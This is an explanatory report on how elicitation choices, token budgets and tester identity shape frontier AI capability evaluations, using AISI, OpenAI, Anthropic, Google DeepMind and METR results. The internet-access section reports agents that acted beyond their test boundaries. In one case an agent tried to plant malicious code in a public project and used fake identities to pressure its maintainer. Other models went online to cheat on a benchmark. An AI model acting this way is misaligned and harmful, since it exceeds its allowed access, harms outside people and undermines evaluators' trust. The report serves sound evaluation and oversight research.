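# How elicitation and the choice of red team change AI capability test results, and why reports leave them out

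## What a capability test measures, and what a company report says about it

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release to look for dangerous abilities, mainly helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. They publish the results in a system card (some companies say "model card" or "model report"), which comes out with the model. Regulators, journalists and other researchers tend to read the card as a description of the model.

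Scores also depend on how the testers run the test. A model that fails a hacking test with a one-line instruction and no tools may pass it with a command line, a better prompt and ten tries. Researchers call this work of bringing out a model's full ability elicitation. Results also depend on who does the testing, since a trained virologist will get different results from a model than a paid volunteer with half an hour. Company reports often leave out much of the information about how the model was elicited and who tested it.

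### What companies do with the results

Testers cannot safely have someone make a weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the process into four steps: specify the risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains its easier parts, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the dangerous task.

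Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. The framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one. OpenAI sets a threshold for each automated test in advance and sends the scores to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. Weak testing can therefore end the inquiry by making the scores too low.

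Other companies have similar schemes. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", which it meant to run often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still starts from such levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser. It matches protections to levels of ability, but it separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet say much in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

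Capability tests can lead a company to pause work on a model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that after a few days of evaluations it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing a new version of its framework. When the model came out in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

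### The parts of elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats elicitation as anything that unlocks or improves a model's latent abilities after training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, and METR (2024), a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, adds examples of what goes wrong without them. The main parts are these:

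- The prompt is the text that sets the task. METR gives the example of a software bug that cuts off part of the instructions, so that the model never sees what it has to do.
- Tools let the model act as well as write. A command line is one, and so is access to the web.
- The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it work in many steps. A simple one might summarise the model's earlier work whenever the record grows too long for it to read.
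- The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A model that checks every step carefully can run out before it finishes.
- The number of attempts matters because models are erratic. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts per flaw and credited whatever any of the five achieved.
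- Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. It can cure a model of describing how somebody else could do the task instead of doing it.
- Removal of refusals deals with the training that makes models decline dangerous requests. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which answers.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to work out in the simplest case. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

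pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 23% in five attempts and about 92% in fifty. An attacker who can check whether an attack worked needs only one success.

Elicitation as a whole can matter as much as a new generation of models. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved results about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

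### The score as a function

Four things go into a result:

score = f(model, test, elicitation, tester)

If a card gives only the model, the test and the score, the reader doesn't know what elicitation or which red team produced that score. The reader therefore cannot tell what the model would have scored with different elicitation or a different red team. The reader also cannot tell whether a higher score than last year's came from a better model or a better scaffold, because comparing the scores shows a difference between the models only if the elicitation and the red team stayed the same.

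*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the tools, settings, means of access and computing budget as part of the subject under evaluation, along with the model's name and version. On that view, every test is of a model in a particular configuration.

In a small example from the Astra card, OpenAI ran the model on 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and got 55.78%. Counting refusals as correct answers raised this to 63.11%. SecureBio ran its own virology test on a pre-release version, left out the questions the model refused, and got 57.8%. The difference matters little here because all three scores are well above 31%, OpenAI's mark for a strong expert.

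On another test in the same card, whether Astra beat the expert mark of 80% depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten, hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% when refusals and evasive answers were counted as correct, a difference of 16 questions. The 90% figure is an upper bound, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong if it had answered them. OpenAI published both numbers and explained the adjustment. A reader who saw only the first number would have placed the model well below the experts.

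The card gives less detail about elicitation in general. OpenAI introduces its capability tests by saying it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It gives more detail for some individual tests. For one on the packaging of viral shells, it lists the data, a Python environment and web search.

Academic papers have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited the literature that evaluates language models. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim without its elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They also illustrate how small shortfalls could add up. If nine settings each retain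 90% of the performance the model could reach, and the effects multiply, 39% of that performance remains. They caution that this figure is not an estimate, because real settings interact and can make up for one another.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

When a model breaks into a test machine, it shows that it has the ability to do so. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, in an early benchmark. When a later project gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them with a single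 attempt and 100% with several.

The function makes the point more exact. A decision about safety needs the highest score that any plausible attacker could reach:

capability = the maximum of f(model, test, e, r), over every elicitation e and person r within the attackers' reach

A single test measures f at one point. If the testers used only methods that attackers also have, their score cannot exceed the maximum and may be far below it.

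High scores can also mislead, though in narrower ways. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the figure. In one task, the model failed to build a working attack from the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Barnett and Thiergart say that a score on a fixed set of questions predicts performance on similar questions better than it predicts performance in the real world.

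METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which a little more work would fix, from "real" ones with no obvious remedy. Spurious failures include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of token budget left, while faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea is a real failure. METR presents this as informed guesswork from experience, not an experimental finding. It wants testers to state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

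A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the testing was likely to bring out that ability. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. If the testing would have brought out a real ability nine times in ten, a failure should lower the reader's estimate to about 9%. If it would have done so only one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Readers can't tell which case applies if a report gives only the failure.

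This matters most for rule-out claims, which say that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed a test or scored low. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in use. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods can't give such a bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on a model's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful ability, and *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have elicited unsuspected abilities from models long after release.

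Barnett and Thiergart grant that, to assess misuse by people, testers need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Testers with a helpful-only model and the means to fine-tune it could in principle do better than any outsider. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests reach that standard, and the testers' advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The advantage also offers little reassurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

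Even in the favourable case, a rule-out claim compares the testers' effort with the attackers', so a reader needs a description of the testers' effort to judge it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company policies on this, among other things. It gave half marks to one framework that listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but never connected them to what attackers would likely try.

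### Red teams, and tests of safeguards

A red team is a group of people or programs that probes a system as an adversary would. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term in the 1960s for those who played the Soviet side in its modelling, against a "blue team" for the United States. The paper looked at six exercises on AI systems and found teams made up of hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or event visitors, and language models. In a capability test, a red team stands in for the users who might try to draw out something dangerous.

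Red-team identity means who the testers are, though not necessarily their names. It covers their expertise and number, who employs and pays them, how long they have, what access they get and what instructions they follow. Feffer and colleagues propose questions on most of these, including whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. They also point out that an internal team's conflict of interest may keep it from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend this but have no power to stop the release.

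Who the testers are affects elicitation, because they do much of it themselves. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, whether they know a subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. A test by generalists on a small budget therefore represents only one kind of attacker.

Red teams also test safeguards, the measures that stop people from using an ability the model has. These include trained refusals, filters that screen conversations, and limits on who gets access. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge and defence separately because either one alone misleads. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, so testing only its knowledge would overstate the risk. Measuring only the refusal rate would understate the risk from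 a model that refuses most requests but gives usable help on the few it answers.

In a capability test, a refusal interferes with the measurement, so OpenAI adjusts for it or switches to a helpful-only model. But a refusal counts as a pass in the Astra card's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. The number of attempts matters differently too. More attempts can only raise a model's score on a capability test. When OpenAI allows an automated attacker n tries, however, a larger n can only lower the safeguard's score, because Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

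## Cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute: how much computing the model may use

The token budget is one of the easiest parts of elicitation to study, because testers can change a single number without changing the model, tasks or scaffold. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. An agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, with tools) uses tokens quickly when it repeatedly rereads a long record of its work. In 2026 AISI raised the budget on its hacking tests, and later did the same on other kinds of test, to see how much the scores would change.

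To keep tests affordable and comparable, testers cap how much computing a model may use, and for years the caps made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often. The caps began to make more difference with models released around November 2025.

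### The March 2026 study

AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each tested models released in or before November 2025 on part of its own private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps of the model's work. AISI's scaffold included a compaction tool, which condensed the model's earlier work so that such long attempts could continue.

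The newer models performed better when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Older models also improved, but less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which included the compaction tool. The model evidently matters, because new models gained more than old ones with the same type of scaffold, but a different scaffold might have produced a different gap.

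### Capability curves on other kinds of test

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, proposes replacing a single score with a capability curve, which shows how a model's score changes as its token budget grows. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. If the curve has flattened, more tokens used in the same way would probably not raise the score.

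The research behind this, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered more than hacking. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. All the models used the same scaffold and made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one condition the model got feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other it got only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Either way, the model could submit again up to 999 times, although a second model ended the attempt if the answers kept repeating. The researchers credited the best answer in each attempt.

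They then compared scores at the largest budget that published tests typically use with scores at their own, larger one:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
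| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's July post reports a much larger gain for software than the table does, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because the table's gains start from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their progress. For mathematics and academic questions, the July post reports a gain of about 22%, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million tokens.

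The "usual" budgets are partly guesswork. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources describing runs of these benchmarks or AISI's hacking tests, and 42 of them included no token budget. Published tests on the two software benchmarks limit time or turns, so the researchers estimated how many tokens their own models had used by the time they would have hit those limits.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as they were given more computing, while the later ones generally kept improving. A low cap on computing can therefore make an old model and a new one look more alike than they are. Across the benchmarks, the newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more consistently.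 They were less consistent in using fewer tokens. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that the models may lack the knowledge, the grading model may not recognise better answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task. Their models did score higher when they could submit several answers, with most of the improvement coming within the first three.

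Software results are also mixed. AISI's March post cites work by METR suggesting that gains at high budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks, and the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens supports this. The case for very large budgets is strongest in hacking, where success rates for all ten models in the paper's data were still rising at 50 million tokens.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

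AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve it. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

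If a is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model ten times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it takes about five times as many. Because AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, the pattern seems to reflect the amount of work in the task and isn't merely the result of models wasting tokens on long tasks. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These numbers grow faster than the fitted exponents imply, so they are best taken as rough orders of magnitude.

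A fixed cap gives a model plenty of tokens for short tasks but too few for long ones. *The Last Ones*, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks), is an extreme example. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would cover about an hour and forty minutes of the 20-hour job, so a failure under that cap would be almost no evidence that the model couldn't finish with a larger budget.

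Individual tasks can fall far from the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes six capture-the-flag tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of reading or trial and error that a model can get through using few tokens.

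### How the budget can decide whether a model crosses a threshold

In AISI's hacking tests, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. This may be because longer tasks need more tokens. Suppose a test contains as many tasks that need 1 to 2 million tokens as tasks that need 2 to 4 million, or 4 to 8 million. Each doubling then brings the same number of new tasks within reach. If so, how much each doubling adds depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model, and the success rate on a test made up mostly of short tasks would level off early.

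AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The figures are hypothetical, but they are easy to work through. Going from 2 million to 50 million is a factor of 25, or about 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

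At 10 million tokens, the formula gives 17.5%. At 20 million it gives about 23%.

Suppose a company decides in advance to treat a score of 20% on this test as a sign of dangerous ability. The model reaches that score at roughly 14 million tokens. If the testers stop at 10 million, they report that it fell short, and under a scheme like OpenAI's the inquiry may end there. With a budget of 20 million, the same model would trigger stronger safeguards on the same tasks with the same scaffold. The threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a token budget.

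A report with two points on the curve would be much more useful than one with a single score. A reader who saw 5% at 2 million and 17.5% at 10 million would know that the model was still improving quickly and was one more doubling from the threshold. Extrapolating much further is risky, because the line has to flatten before the success rate reaches 100%, and some problems may be beyond the model with any amount of computing.

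### Time horizons and the apparent speed of progress

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 80%. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

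AISI made the February estimate with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it knew to be low. It kept the cap to compare new models with old ones, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

In July AISI estimated horizons at larger token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models of the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months under the small budget, 60% faster growth would double it about every 2.9 months. This is only a rough illustration, because AISI fitted the 4.7-month figure to a longer run of models.

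The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. As of May, only six of AISI's tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Unless AISI added longer tasks before July, the estimate is longer than any task in the test and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI had also timed few people on the six longest tasks.

There is a good case for holding the token cap constant to measure a trend. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a constant low cap understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. A two-hour time horizon measured under a 2.5-million-token cap also doesn't justify claiming that a model can't carry out a four-hour attack.

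### Whether attackers would spend this much

Attempts in these studies cost little, even at high token limits. This matters because a test would be of limited use if it measured something that no attacker would pay for. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost around $10, and none reached $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few of the hardest approaching $100. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for runs of up to 100 million tokens on *The Last Ones*. By comparison, twenty hours of an expert's time, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $2,000.

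Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running a model may rise. The model may be taking on larger jobs, which a person would also charge more for, or it may need more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Only the second makes the model less cost-effective compared with a person. For example, $80 is a lot to spend on a chatbot session, but it is little for a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours.

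Later results do not contradict this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

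The cost falls more heavily on testers than on attackers. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at $10 an attempt, cost about $3,550 for one model, and the total would approach $21,000 if every attempt cost close to $60. An attacker with one target pays only for attempts at that target. Testers may therefore set a low cap because of their budget, even though attackers could easily spend more.

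Irregular proposes a more careful measure, cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If attempts cost $10 and 30% of them succeed, each success costs about $33. At $60 an attempt and the same success rate, it would cost $200. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed and very long ones spend more and more on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular suggest using the budget with the lowest cost per success as a guide to how large a budget to set.

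That low point is the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success, which may be far below the budget that shows what the model can do. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt uses its whole budget, a 2-million-token budget with a 5% success rate takes an average of 40 million tokens per success. The average is about 37 million with a budget of 3 million, 57 million with 10 million, and 167 million with 50 million. The 3-million-token budget therefore uses the fewest tokens per success, but the model succeeds only 8% of the time and looks well short of the 20% threshold. A criminal willing to break into any of a thousand companies might choose that budget, but a spy agency that wants one particular network would use longer runs, because the shorter ones may never get in.

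The objection has some force. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the rate of AISI's most expensive attempts, that would cost around $1,200, which is enough to put off some casual users. The ranges that AISI described in May also simulate small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. On a defended network, every extra hour of failed attempts gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

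The right budget depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end of a capability curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end shows what well-funded groups could do. As the price of tokens falls, more people can afford to get the high-end results.

### Taking away the internet

Testers also choose which tools a model gets, and in 2026 several began to restrict internet access. AISI had been giving agents in its cyber ranges open access. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, says this let agents download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

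On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers its review of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it had to go outside the exercise to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in other runs. Irregular describes an incident of its own in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had given a simulated target an invented company name that matched a real web domain, and in a small fraction of cases models considered attacking it.

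AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that it could resume most of its testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which was previously standard in the cyber ranges. Anthropic went further that month and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

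These precautions are sensible, but they may push scores below what attackers with internet access could get from the same model. The size of the gap depends on the task. AISI had equipped the agents in *The Last Ones* with Kali Linux, a large collection of hacking tools, so an agent there might lose little by being offline. An agent that needs the manual for an unusual device, or code published last week, would have to work from memory. A sealed test also leaves out deceiving real people, which human attackers do routinely and an agent may attempt, as the July incident showed.

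Internet access can also raise scores by letting models cheat. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* recounts a separate incident at OpenAI in July, in which models got online during a hacking benchmark and identified the website Hugging Face as a likely source of information about it. That same month, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model's score drops after testers cut off the internet, the score alone doesn't show whether the model lost a tool that attackers would have or a way to cheat.

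AISI's incident report doesn't compare scores with and without internet access. To measure the effect, testers could run the same model on the same tasks with no internet, with copies of selected tools and documents, and with monitored access to the live internet. They could then read the records of the tasks where the outcome changed. AISI says it is building network controls that keep the tests realistic while limiting what an agent can reach, which is close to the second setup.

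Monitoring may also affect results. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a new Anthropic filter that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. It can block an action and end the task. If the filter stops a task by mistake and the testers count it as a failure, the model will look less capable than it is.

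## AI research tasks: the same models scored by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR

In its token studies, AISI could raise the number of tokens and keep everything else the same. When two organisations test the same model, their tests usually differ in several ways, and readers have to work out which differences affected the results. This happened in early 2025 with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks. Companies run tests like these because a model that could do AI research on its own could speed up the development of more capable models.

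Each task takes a skilled person several hours. In one, the agent has to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the model that comes out of it. In another, it has to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual designs. The score compares the agent's result with the solution it starts from and with one that an expert wrote:

normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (expert's result − starting result)

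If the starting solution earns 10 points on a task's own scale, the expert's earns 60 and the agent's earns 22, the agent scores 0.24. An agent that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

### Two scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions about safety. He complained that the companies rarely explained why their results implied safety, or what result would have changed their minds. He also accused them of under-elicitation, taking much of his evidence from a comparison he had already made in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*.

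Anthropic tested two of its models on four RE-Bench tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which many people call Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. METR had previously scored the older model at 0.51 on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for the older model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said the improvement over the older model was within the noise. It also warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", because of differences in internal infrastructure that it hoped to reduce later. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation. He thought Anthropic should have included METR's result and discussed how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation and how much from a different way of reporting.

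The card describes elicitation in general terms for all the tests of autonomous work. Anthropic gave the model tools, revised the prompts after studying failures, and tried self-reflection and external memory. But the card does not state the time limit or number of runs for the RE-Bench tasks. Stein-Perlman noticed that one task had only four runs, although scores varied a lot between runs.

METR allows an agent a total amount of time, which it can divide into many short runs or a few long ones, and credits the best result. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also describes using a "best-of-k" scaffold, which makes k attempts and keeps the best. Anthropic reported an average. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from how the two organisations combined their runs, a possibility that Stein-Perlman raised but had not investigated.

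The cause matters for interpreting the scores. If only the counting differed, Anthropic's agent may have been as good as METR's in a typical run, and Anthropic could have produced a comparable figure from its existing records. If METR had a better scaffold, or Anthropic's infrastructure hindered its agent, 0.21 was too low even as a measure of a single run.

More detail about the runs would help separate these explanations. US AISI (2024), the American counterpart of the British institute, tested Sonnet 3.6 before its release, partly on software and AI development. Its report includes distributions of the number of messages the agent sent before submitting an answer and the time its tools took to run. Figures like these can show whether an agent gave up early or spent its time waiting for a slow machine.

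The gap doesn't by itself disprove Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 3.7 was below its threshold for automating research. A score of 0.51 is only about halfway from the starting solution to the expert's, and Anthropic had other evidence, including a software test on which the model scored 23% against a threshold of 50%. But if Sonnet 3.6 could already reach 0.51, a score of 0.24 for its successor made the remaining distance look much larger than it was.

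### How Google's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.73

Google DeepMind is a cleaner case because it changed how it scored its own test. Stein-Perlman reported that the company first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.15 on RE-Bench, then changed the figure to about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives an average normalised score of 0.73 for the March version of the model. Google says in a note that it "recalculated" the result using METR's methodology. The word suggests that Google combined its existing runs differently and did not build a better agent.

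The rest of the card still used the old way of counting. Google wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average and was "still far from matching human performance". It also cited the model's poor median performance as a reason to think it couldn't substantially accelerate AI research. Those statements may be true of a typical run, but they are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 0.73, which describes what an agent could achieve by keeping its best work.

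In June 2025 Google explained a calculation of this kind in more detail. It gave the agent a notional 32 hours per task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the 45-minute runs, Google ran the agent 64 times on each task, repeatedly drew 43 of those runs at random, and took the highest score in each draw. The best runs scored between 50% and 125% of what the best human-written solutions scored.

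Google still concluded that the model was below its alert threshold. It had set that threshold higher than human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so models should match people on them early. That argument is reasonable, but it is different from saying that the model's median score was poor. Readers also need to know whether a threshold applies to typical runs or to the best of 43, since a model may be far below it on one measure and above it on the other.

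The change at Google makes it more plausible that counting explains much of the gap between Anthropic and METR, but it can't settle the matter because the tests differed. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access, which it didn't allow. One of these, which involved solving programming problems in Rust, was among the four that Anthropic used. Besides the difference in scoring, Google's 0.73 and Anthropic's 0.24 therefore have only three tasks in common.

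### What pass@k adds to an average

Under the earlier formula for pass@k, an agent with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has this chance of solving it at least once in eight:

1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

This is an illustration, and its resemblance to Google's two figures is a coincidence. Google's 0.15 was an average score, not a probability of success, and its agent had many more than eight runs. RE-Bench gives partial credit, so what matters is the highest score among several runs. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.15 but the highest is 0.8, so an agent that usually makes little or no progress can still produce one good piece of work in a day.

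Readers can't work out pass@k from a published average. Anthropic's software test had 42 tasks that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and Sonnet 3.7 solved an average of 9.65 of them, or about 23%. If it had a 23% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solved the same tasks and always failed the others, it would still solve only about 23%. Real models fall somewhere in between, and readers need the success rate on each task to find out where.

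Anthropic averaged over runs on that test. It had once planned to count a task as passed after a single success in ten tries, reasoning that a model that passes 10% of the time "can likely be easily improved" to do much better. Stein-Perlman agrees with the old rule but acknowledges that someone reasonable at Anthropic disagrees with him. In the same system card, Anthropic credited the best of up to 30 attempts at each hacking task. The two kinds of result appear a few pages apart, and a reader who compares them without noticing the different scoring would underestimate the model's research ability relative to its hacking ability.

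### When the best attempt is the right one to count

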